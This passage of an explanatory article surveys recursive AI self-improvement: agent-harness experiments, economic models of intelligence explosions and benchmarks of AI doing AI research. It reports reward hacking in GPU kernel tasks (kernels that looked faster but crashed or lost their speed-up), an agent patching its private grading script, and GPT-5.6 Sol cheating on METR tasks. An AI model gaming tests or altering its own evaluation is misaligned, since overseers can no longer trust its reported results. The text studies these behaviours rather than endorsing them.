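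The second major change is to memory. The starting agent put the full history of its attempts into every prompt for a new draft or improvement, and some of its runs ended because the prompt no longer fitted in the model's context window. The final agent includes only a short summary. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically about 7 times shorter on MLE-Bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. Shorter prompts cost less, so when the budget is in dollars, they leave money for more attempts. If at least 15% of its solutions have had bugs, the final agent also adds up to three recurring error messages to the prompt as a warning.

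Some of the new code did nothing. One rule was meant to stop the agent from submitting a solution with a lucky score, but it never changed the agent's choice when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it on the held-out runs. They say it is unclear which parts of the final agent produce its gains.

Another change affected the grading. In one task, a single failed test case made the private scoring script crash on every case, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. The researchers point out that the loop repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. But the repair shows that an agent's code could affect how its private grade was calculated, so part of the rise in that grade may come from the patch. The results on the outside benchmarks don't have this problem.

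### Less reward hacking

The researchers also looked for reward hacking when the agents wrote kernels for graphics chips, a task the loop had not used for selection. The agents could see how fast a kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then inserted the kernels into the training code of real models, testing 38 kernel-model combinations. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel looked at least slightly faster in isolation but then crashed in training or kept less than half of its speed-up.

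The rate was 55% for the starting agent, 39% for the agent from step 47 and 32% for the final agent. The human-engineered agent also scored 39%, so the final agent beat it by about three of the 38 cases.

The private grade never measured this behaviour. One possible cause of the drop is a reminder that the final agent adds to every request for code, saying that a hidden test will decide the score and that solutions should be robust. Selection on private scores may also have favoured agents whose solutions generalise. Srikanth and colleagues didn't test the changes separately, so the cause is unknown. A rate of 32% is still high for an agent whose results people might want to use without checking.

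### The ignition test

To test for recursive gain, the researchers put an improved agent in the outer loop to find further improvements. They call this an ignition test because they expect self-improvement to accelerate only if an improved agent does this job better than the agent that discovered it.

The agent from step 47 was the best one after the first 50 steps. It did the rewriting in three runs, and the human-engineered agent did it in three others. All six runs lasted 50 steps and started from the step-47 agent's code, so in half of them the agent began by editing a copy of itself.

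Runs led by the improved agent ended with an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for runs led by the human-engineered agent. The improved agent's average reached roughly its final level after about 20 steps, while the other's took about 40. If that difference is real, the improved agent needs about half as many attempts to get equally far.

Three runs per group are too few to tell whether the improved agent is a better improver. Even if all three of its runs had beaten the other three, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three. The averages differ by 0.002, which is too little to mean anything given how much the final grades varied within each group.

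The final grade may also be a poor measure of the improver. The original run ended at 0.778, almost exactly the same as both sides of the test. Perhaps Gemini 3 Flash can't do much better on these tasks within the budget, whatever the harness. Good and mediocre improvers would then differ only in how fast they reached that grade. But two sets of curves can differ in many ways, so researchers who choose a measure after seeing them can easily pick a difference that arose by chance.

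Srikanth and colleagues therefore call the test inconclusive and claim no advantage for either agent. Still, an agent from the middle of an eight-day run did not do obviously worse in the outer loop than one that took people two years to develop. Huxiu describes a four-level scale that Weco uses for claims about self-improvement. Weco claims only Level 1, at which self-improvement is a better use of resources than human development. Level 2 requires the improved agent to be a better improver, and Level 3 requires progress to keep speeding up on the same budget.

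### What a decisive test would need

A decisive test would, like the ignition test, give both improvers the same starting agent, budget and models. It would repeat the comparison from several starting agents, since a single one might happen to suit one of the improvers. It would also score the resulting agents on held-out tasks, whereas the ignition test used the grade that had guided the search.

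The researchers would have to choose the measure in advance. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* notes that the final score on a fixed budget, the area under the learning curve and the resources needed to reach a set score measure different things. It also recommends reporting absolute gains, because one improver can look better than another even when both made the system worse.

Above all, the test would need more runs. Let $s$ be the standard deviation between runs with the same improver, and $d$ the difference the researchers want to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level, each improver needs about

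$$n \approx 15.7\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

runs. This means 16 runs each if the difference is as large as the typical variation between runs, and 63 each if it is half as large. Three runs each could reliably detect only a difference more than twice as large as that variation.

At the speed of the original run, 50 steps take about four days, so 32 runs would take about 128 days one after another, or much less in parallel. The cost depends mainly on how much it costs to grade each candidate. Suppose grading takes 30 task attempts at $5 each, which is Weco's limit per attempt on two of its outside benchmarks. A 50-step run would then cost $7,500, and 32 runs would cost $240,000. Testing the 32 final agents on ALE-Bench, MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2 under Weco's limits would add at most $28,000.

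Srikanth and colleagues call a definitive comparison prohibitively costly. But by this rough estimate, it would cost less than a thousandth of the $650 million that Recursive Superintelligence raised, so a better-funded company could easily run it. Evidence that the gains compound would cost several times as much, because the researchers would have to repeat the test with the winner's successors.

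### Other improved improvers

Several other experiments from 2026 changed the improver, but not all of them compared the old and new versions. In *Bilevel Autoresearch* (Qu and Lu, 2026), an outer loop writes new search methods for Karpathy's autoresearch and increases its improvement fivefold, using extra computation. The outer loop doesn't use those methods itself, and Qu and Lu leave that as a possible next step. *Skill$^{\infty}$* (2026) describes an agent that rewrote its own instructions for improving other instructions, and raised the score of those instructions from 0.55 to 0.83. The agent had been too ready to choose candidates that only tied with the current version, and the rewrite reduced the share of these it chose from 83% to 54%.

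Zhang and colleagues' transfer test of Hyperagents was closer to a swap test, but part of the gain came from fixing an output format.

Comparisons of improvers can easily mislead, as an experiment with a simulated robot arm shows. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, Yang and Xu (2026) used a language model with fixed weights to control the arm. The model could rewrite the rules and facts in its harness, as well as the instructions for improving them. At first, the rewritten instructions filled up with advice specific to that arm and did no better than the originals. Yang and Xu then required the instructions to apply to any robot, and the system accepted one rewrite.

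Yang and Xu tested the original and rewritten instructions in three fresh improvement runs each. The harnesses from the new instructions succeeded in 229 of 297 attempts on one held-out set, compared with 166 for the original, and in 214 compared with 138 on another. The evidence is weaker than almost 300 attempts on each side would suggest, because the instructions produced only three harnesses each and success varied greatly between them. Two of the three runs with the original instructions kept the starting harness, which accounts for most of the gap. When Yang and Xu treated each run as one observation, chance alone would have produced differences at least this large 15% of the time on the first set and 10% on the second.

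The new instructions also failed a safety criterion that Yang and Xu had set in advance. The arm touched the table in two held-out attempts with one of the new harnesses, and in none with the harnesses from the original instructions. Two contacts are too few to show that the new instructions are less safe, but they kept to their criterion and did not claim a verified recursive gain.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest positive result, from testing MetaRSI-v1 on a 35-billion-parameter model. The system's improver decides when to write training data, edit the harness or train the weights, and how to do each. After a first round of improvement, a higher-level agent rewrote the improver. The original and rewritten improvers then worked on the same system with the same budget. The original added an average of 4.9 points across four held-out benchmarks and five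 repetitions, and the rewritten one added 7.2. The rewritten improver was ahead on every benchmark, by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

This is a swap test with a positive result, but it leaves out the resources used to rewrite the improver because Tan and colleagues counted them in a separate budget. A full comparison would let the original improver use the same amount for further search.

Tan and colleagues continued both branches to five rounds, rewriting the improver again after each round in one of them. That branch gained 26.2 points in total and the other 20.7. Gains per round shrank in both branches, though Tan and colleagues describe the growing gap as compounding. Between the second and fifth rounds, the gains fell from 7.2 to 1.4 points with the rewrites and from 4.9 to 0.7 without them, so the gap grew by 2.3 points in the second round but only 0.7 in the fifth. After the second round, the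 improvers in the two branches were working on different systems, and the better system probably had fewer easy improvements left, so the later rounds don't show whether the rewritten improver was still getting better. With the rewrites, the gain per round first fell below 1.5 points in the fifth round, only one round later than without them.

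## When feedback turns into acceleration

Even with Tan and colleagues' rewritten improvers, the gains shrank from round to round. Progress speeds up only if the improver gets better faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find. Economists had already modelled this balance for ordinary research, and several groups have recently applied that model to AI.

### The basic condition

Let $A$ be the quality of AI software, meaning how much research a given amount of compute can do. In a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, the speed of improvement is

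$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\, R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

where $R$ is research effort and $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is the return to effort. If $\lambda = 0.7$, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.6 times as fast, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If $\beta = 0.5$ and effort stays the same, the growth rate falls by 29% each time $A$ doubles.

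With a fixed number of human researchers, growth therefore slows down. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of compute $C$. As the philosopher Toby Ord explains (Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*), the amount of AI labour is then compute multiplied by efficiency, so $R = CA$. Substituting this and dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\, C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

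The growth rate rises with $A$ only if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. More compute, $C$, makes progress faster but does not affect this condition, so having twice as many chips does not bring a company closer to accelerating progress.

Each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. Two cases with the same first doubling soon diverge:

| | $\lambda = 0.7$, $\beta = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.7$ |
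|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 times | 1.15 times |
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 42 months |
| First ten doublings together | 70 months | 242 months |
| All doublings together | 93 months | no limit |

The 93 months is the sum of an infinite series, $12/(1-2^{-0.2})$.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains the condition for acceleration without exponents. In its example, one AI researcher writes a paper a month, and after two months the two papers have made the software efficient enough to run a second researcher on the same chips. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, so progress speeds up. Six papers would take them three months, so progress would slow down. The pace stays the same if the second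 doubling takes four papers, twice as many as the first.

A feedback loop can produce fast progress even while it is slowing down. In one of Forethought's examples, the first doubling of software performance takes a month and each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in under a year.

### Why the infinity is an artefact

In the first case, $A$ becomes infinite after 93 months, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. The model stops being realistic well before then. After 43 doublings, the software is about 9 trillion times as good as at the start, and the next doubling takes less than a day. Infinitely many more doublings must then occur in the last week or so.

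One reason progress can't become infinite in a finite time is that software has limits. No program running on a pocket calculator could match a top scientist. Another is what Ord calls the generation time, the time one trip round the feedback loop takes. The equation assumes that every tiny improvement immediately helps to find the next, but developers have to train, test and deploy a new model before it can contribute. If that takes three months, there are only four generations in a year, and four finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one, however large they are. For progress to become infinite, the generation time would have to shrink rapidly towards zero.

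Forethought suggests that developers could shorten each generation by using some of the efficiency gains to speed up training. Software that is twice as efficient can train an equally good model in half the time, but developers can't use the same gain to make the model more capable.

Growth can also be faster than exponential and still be finite at every later time. Ord's example is $dA/dt = A \log A$. If $A$ starts at 2, it reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. The usual model can't produce this pattern because it allows only powers of $A$. Ord also points out that if $A$ measures efficiency, the model describes a "labour explosion", with more and more AI workers who are no cleverer than the first ones.

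### Estimates of the return to research

$\lambda > \beta$ is the same as $r > 1$, where $r = \lambda/\beta$ is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Researchers can estimate $r$ from human work by comparing the growth of a field's workforce with the progress of its software. Forethought relies mainly on an Epoch AI estimate for image recognition, which is 1.4 with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

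Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, adjusted the figure of 1.4 for the situation after AI has taken over all AI research:

| Adjustment | Estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, unadjusted | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Improvements after pre-training count too | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
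| Researchers can't pick easy ideas at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

They estimate that $r$ is between 0.4 and 3.6, and that there is about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate. The median is only just above 1, and it depends on rough judgements. The first adjustment, for example, doubles $r$ on the basis of small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without it, the median would be below 1.

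Davidson and Houlden add a ceiling to avoid an infinity, and $r$ falls steadily to zero as software approaches it. They guess that the ceiling is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first AI that can automate AI research. If $r$ starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is ten orders of magnitude away, $r$ drops below 1 a sixth of the way there, when software is nearly 50 times better. Progress then slows, but from a high speed. In their model, automation initially speeds up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. Their simulations give a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in under a year and a 20% chance of more than ten. They don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

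### How strong the loop is now

Those estimates assume full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the current feedback loop, which still includes people, is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. They define this as a state in which AI systems are sufficient to speed up progress in AI capabilities, without growth in human labour, training compute or any other outside input. Without the condition on outside inputs, much of the recent progress could be mistaken for feedback, because training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

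Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. Write $\dot A$ for the speed at which algorithms improve and $C$ for the capability of AI models (not compute, as above). Acceleration sustains itself if

$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones, and it is weak when ideas get harder to find. The product is the indirect effect through the models, since better algorithms make models more capable and more capable models find better algorithms faster. In the basic model the first term is $1-\beta$ and the product is $\lambda$, so the condition is again $\lambda > \beta$. But elasticities can change over time, so in this version a loop can start out too weak to meet the condition and strengthen later.

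For a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors whose product must exceed 1:

- The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year.
- The response of capability to algorithms is about 6.5. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
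- The response of research effort to capability is the unknown, and it has to be at least $1/6.5$, or about 15% more effort per point.

At 15% per point, doubling efficiency doubles research effort, which is just enough to keep the growth rate constant.

The recent figure appears to be about 9% per point. Studies in early 2025 had found no clear benefit from AI assistance. Claude models had gained 16 points since then, and Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A 9% gain for each of those 16 points compounds to about a fourfold increase. At this rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by slightly less than 50%, about half of what the loop needs.

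Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. It also covers only people's work, and research needs compute too. However, the 9% is an average over the whole period, and they expect the latest points to have added more than the earlier ones.

The return to research matters just as much. One estimate they list, covering every stage of model development, puts the growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still tripled, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so the loop would already sustain itself. But inputs may also have grown faster than assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In a summary for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they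 can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues are least certain about how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress. Studies of uplift (how many times more work a researcher gets done with AI) usually compare AI with no AI, but the condition for acceleration depends on the extra benefit of a slightly better model. The researchers would like a randomised trial to measure that extra benefit, and more data from companies on how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI agents.

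A feedback loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, training would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Progress might also accelerate only in work that is easy to check, such as optimising code, and leave most of the economy unaffected. But a company that earns more from its models can buy more chips, and this additional feedback loop could sustain an acceleration that software improvements alone could not.

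### The criticality number

The threshold is easier to picture as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines it for a small gain in research capability, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi\, a}{h}$$

Here $a$ is how much the gain could raise later research productivity, $\chi$ is the share of this benefit that survives review, testing and deployment, and $h$ is how much harder the next gain becomes. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next when $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1 and fade when it is below 1. If the whole benefit survives and arrives at once, the basic model gives $\mathcal{R} = \lambda/\beta$.

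For example, suppose a gain could make research 12% more productive, but only half of that increase survives, and the next gain is 8% harder to find. Then $\mathcal{R} = 0.75$. If the company improves its testing and review so that 80% survives, $\mathcal{R}$ rises to 1.2 with no change to the model. The loop can therefore cross the threshold at any level of AI capability.

Burtsev accounts for the delay in the loop, which can make it hard to notice when $\mathcal{R}$ rises above 1. However much research a lab does, a small lead can't grow faster than $\ln \mathcal{R}/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the length of a development cycle. With $\mathcal{R} = 1.2$ and a six-month cycle, the lead takes at least 23 months to double. Benchmark scores could look much the same as before, while a well-funded lab with $\mathcal{R}$ below 1 improves faster.

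Several labs can also exceed the threshold together even if none does alone. If two labs each have an $\mathcal{R}$ of 0.6 from their own work and each gains another 0.5 from the other's published results and tools, their joint $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.1. The values in Burtsev's scenarios are illustrative, not estimates of today's $\mathcal{R}$.

### When experiments hold back thinking

The basic model leaves out experiments. Researchers have to test their ideas, and experiments on AI models need a lot of compute. If compute is fixed, a growing population of AI researchers has to share the same chips. Whether this stops an acceleration depends on how well more thinking can replace experiments, for instance by designing smaller ones or predicting which are worth running.

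Economists measure how easily compute can replace labour with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimises its costs increases its compute per worker by $\sigma$%. Compute and labour are substitutes if $\sigma$ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If $\sigma$ is zero, the lab needs them in fixed proportions, like cars and steering wheels.

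The difference is enormous when one input becomes abundant. Suppose compute and labour start with equal weight, compute stays fixed and only the number of AI researchers grows. The standard formula gives these levels of effective research, compared with the start:

| Researchers | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 1$ | $\sigma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times as many | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
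| A million times as many | 2.0 | 1,000 | 250,500 |

With $\sigma = 0.5$, no number of AI researchers can more than double the effective research.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show how this changes the condition for explosive growth. If $\sigma$ is above 1, the condition is still $\lambda > \beta$. If $\sigma$ is exactly 1, only labour's share of research counts, and the condition becomes $(1-\gamma)\lambda > \beta$, where $\gamma$ is compute's share. If $\sigma$ is below 1, growth explodes only if $\beta$ is negative, meaning that each idea makes the next one easier to find. Human researchers could then cause an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

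They estimated $\sigma$ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got two incompatible answers. The first was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. The second was −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that labour can't replace experimental compute at all.

The estimates differ because they measure compute differently. The first counts raw computing operations, which became far cheaper relative to wages. The labs responded by spending a larger share of their budgets on compute, as they would if it could replace labour. The second counts experiments close to the size of the latest models. These models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as each operation got cheaper. The labs still spent a larger share on compute,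 as they would if they couldn't manage without the experiments.

Whitfill and Wu don't think the data show which version is right. The first has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of the latest models shouldn't have changed the result. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant over time, which is a serious weakness in the second estimate.

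Better software can ease the compute bottleneck. Forethought points out that more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This helps if experiments of a fixed size remain informative, but much less if researchers have to test ideas on ever larger models.

Even $\sigma = 1$, which Davidson and Houlden assume, can prevent acceleration. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts the share of compute at about two-thirds, which cuts the return to thinking to a third of its value and leaves it below 1. Davidson and Houlden reduced $r$ only from 4 to 3 to account for the compute bottleneck, partly because growing compute hadn't increased the number of near-frontier experiments in the past. Dividing $r$ by three at that step would have put their median below 1.

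Labs could help settle this by randomly varying how much compute each research team gets, as Ho and Whitfill propose. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper option: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### More copies or more capable models

Thinking involves many tasks, and AI may be able to do only some of them. In the basic model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

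Acceleration requires growth in both capability and efficiency. If AI can do only half the tasks, people have to do the rest, and even unlimited AI labour raises research output only about sixfold, using Tadepalli's elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61. If capability grows without efficiency, AI can do more tasks, but the same compute has to cover all of them. Each kind of progress has its own return, and both returns must be above 1.

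Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22, based on the growing length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. The return for efficiency is only 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Progress eventually accelerated in 49% of simulations. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty. Progress accelerated in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

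Despite this result, the loop could still be too weak today, because Tadepalli's condition describes what eventually happens if the trends continue. The model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, not compute for experiments and training, so the real chance of acceleration with fixed compute may be lower than 49%.

### Levelling off when the reachable changes stay fixed

Most self-improving agents built so far slow down rather than accelerate. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argue that an agent which keeps revising its own work must level off if the set of changes it can reach stays fixed. For example, if the best reachable score is 1 and the agent starts at 0.4, its total gains can't exceed 0.6. It can gain 0.01 per round for at most 60 rounds, so its gains must eventually shrink towards zero.

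Adding agents doesn't raise this ceiling if the system only picks the best answer, since that answer can't be better than what the best agent can produce. The system can get past the ceiling only if the set of changes it can reach keeps growing, and even that isn't enough if the gains get smaller as the set grows. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that an agent can enlarge the set by rewriting its harness while its weights stay fixed. For example, an agent might write a script that runs tests in isolation, which would let it check patches it couldn't check before. The researchers still assume that the weights set a final ceiling.

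The expected decline appeared in two sets of data. On 55 real software issues, the stronger of two Claude models raised its average best score by 0.156 in the first round of revision, 0.068 in the second and 0.029 in the third. In 401 programming sessions at a software company, the amount of code that developers changed with AI help usually fell from one saved version to the next.

Neither result shows why the gains shrank. On the software issues, the agent stopped working on a task once it passed, so later rounds had fewer and harder tasks. The AI sessions show the same kind of decline as 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that large early changes followed by polishing are normal in editing, and that their data can't show that a fixed set of reachable changes causes the decline.

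The argument also applies only to scores with a maximum. A fixed benchmark stops being informative as scores approach that maximum, so flat scores are weak evidence against acceleration unless the tasks get harder as the system improves.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe an experiment that could identify the cause, but they haven't run it. It would keep the model fixed and compare four harnesses: one with no tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that lets the agent write and keep new tools. Every agent would continue for the full number of rounds, even after passing a task. If their explanation is right, progress with each of the first three harnesses should level off, at a higher level if an added tool makes new tasks solvable. Only the fourth should be able to raise that level during a run. If all four solve the same tasks, these harnesses don't expand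 the range of changes the agent can reach.

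## Testing whether AI can do AI research

In Tadepalli's model, acceleration depends partly on the share of research tasks that AI can do. That share is easier to study than the whole feedback loop, because researchers can give an agent a piece of research and check what comes back. A project has roughly five parts: choosing a question, proposing a method, implementing it, running the experiments and judging the result. The main tests hand different parts to the model:

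| Task | Question | Method | Implementation | Running | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up training code | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Post-train a model for set benchmarks | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rewrite a training algorithm | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Invent a training method | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Answer an unpublished research question | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
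| Suggest the next step in a research session | No | Yes | No | No | Partly |

People supply the question in every row. In the first three rows they also supply the score, so an agent can do well without being able to tell whether a result matters.

### Tasks with a fixed score

An early test, METR's RE-Bench (2024), compared agents with human experts on seven research-engineering problems under time limits. Some tests from that period are now too easy. In CORE-Bench, a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later.

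Anthropic also runs its own test on every model it releases. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can, and the faster version must still give correct results. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up.

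This is a huge improvement at a real part of the job, but it doesn't mean that Claude could make Anthropic's own training runs 52 times as fast. Such a speed-up is possible only if the starting code is very slow, and experts have already spent years optimising the code that trains leading models. AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini's training code, for example, cut training time by only 1%. The human comparison also stops at a 4-fold speed-up, so it doesn't show how far a person would get in a week.

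Post-training leaves an agent more to decide. In PostTrainBench, an agent has limited time to train a small base model to do well on question-answering benchmarks. The benchmark compares the result with an instruction-tuned version that developers have already released. Chi, Li and colleagues point out in *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) that the agent's most important choices are which data to collect and which model to start from, not how the model learns.

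*PARETORSI-GYM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can keep improving a model in several subjects at once. An agent searches Hugging Face, a public store of datasets, for training data in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and code. Over five rounds, it fine-tunes the model on the data it selects, sees the results on practice benchmarks and revises its selection. The final scores come from held-out questions in the same subjects.

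The researchers used three base models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, with Claude Opus 5, raised the held-out scores by an average of 2.3 points. OpenAI's Codex, with GPT-5.6 Sol, raised them by 0.6, and a third agent with a DeepSeek model lowered them by 0.3. These figures are for the round with the highest practice scores, which was not the last round in seven of nine cases.

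About three-quarters of Claude Code's gain came from one base model, Ministral-3-3B, whose score on medical questions rose from 23.7% to 38.5%. Before training, that model often didn't end its answers properly, so some of the rise may reflect better formatting. The other two base models had slightly lower average scores after Claude Code's last round than at the start. By the last round, mathematics scores had fallen on all three base models with both Claude Code and Codex. With the same underlying model, the gain ranged from 0.2 to 4.3 points depending on the harness, which also mattered for AIDE² on outside benchmarks.

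OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna by itself from a fairly vague prompt, according to The Decoder. But Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that the 81-page system card, OpenAI's safety report on these models, doesn't mention this, which makes it hard for outsiders to check how much people contributed.

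### The RSI Index

OpenAI's RSI Index, which first appeared with GPT-5.6 in July 2026, combines several kinds of research work into one score. According to Huxiu, it covers debugging research systems, optimising kernels and training recipes, running machine-learning experiments and helping to improve another model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%.

OpenAI has not published the full tasks, their weights or the formula that combines them. Huxiu therefore warns against reading 57.9% as a pass rate, or as the distance covered towards full recursive self-improvement. The 16-point rise is also hard to interpret. If debugging and kernels made up half the index, a 32-point gain on those alone would explain all of it, with no progress on experiments or on improving other models. Even a score of 100% wouldn't show that a model could do AI research by itself, since the index may leave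 out the hardest parts.

OpenAI's later ratings are coarser. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed none of the GPT-5.6 models at High for AI self-improvement, the tier below Critical. In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High and GPT-6.2 Sol below High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Astra therefore crossed the threshold for High, but the rating alone doesn't show by how much.

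The OpenRSI Index, a separate project with a similar name, scores agents against the human training recipe they start from, in environments that outsiders can inspect. It is still a preview. One run of a sample pre-training task uses 18,432 hours of Nvidia H100 chip time, or about $37,000 at $2 an hour, so repeating each run enough times to average out luck would be expensive.

Cheating can also make a score unusable. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete about half the time. After METR discarded the attempts in which Sol cheated, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% range from 13 to 11,400, and METR doesn't consider it a robust measurement. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol would not enable fully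 automated AI research and development.

### Rewriting a training algorithm

Chi and colleagues designed AI4AI-Bench to test whether agents can improve the training algorithm itself. It contains ten research code bases, each with a different kind of algorithm, such as fine-tuning, reward modelling or pruning (removing weights from a finished model). The agent has four hours on one Nvidia B300 chip to rewrite the algorithm, guided by a quick practice measure. The new code then runs from scratch for up to twelve hours, and an evaluator that the agent can't access scores the result.

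A score of 0 means the model has learned nothing useful, 0.1 matches the original algorithm and 1 is a perfect result. Above 0.1, the score is

$$0.1 + 0.9\times\frac{\text{improvement over the original}}{\text{distance from the original to a perfect result}}$$

For example, if a change to the pruning algorithm lowers a model's prediction error from 3.98 to 2.79, it closes 30% of the distance to zero error and scores about 0.37.

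Chi and colleagues tested six systems at various levels of reasoning effort, in 290 attempts overall. The average score was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts, the system did worse than the original algorithm. The scores look low partly because a perfect result is often impossible. For example, no language model can predict text without error. The benchmark also has no scores from human experts, so it doesn't show how far agents are behind people.

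Of the agents' 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 adjusted things like hyperparameters or running time but left the learning procedure alone. The other 122 changed the objective, the learning rule, the feedback or the data, and their average score was 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the first group. More reasoning effort raised the share of submissions with these deeper changes from 8% to 64% and the average score from 0.094 to 0.196. However, stronger systems and higher effort may produce both deeper changes and better code, so these averages don't prove that the deeper changes caused the higher scores.

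### Inventing a method

In October 2026, Epoch AI set a harder problem, testing whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), is a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and neither had internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars, to beat a strong existing method.

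On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. With similar training times and only the parts of its method that followed the rules, Sol achieved 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

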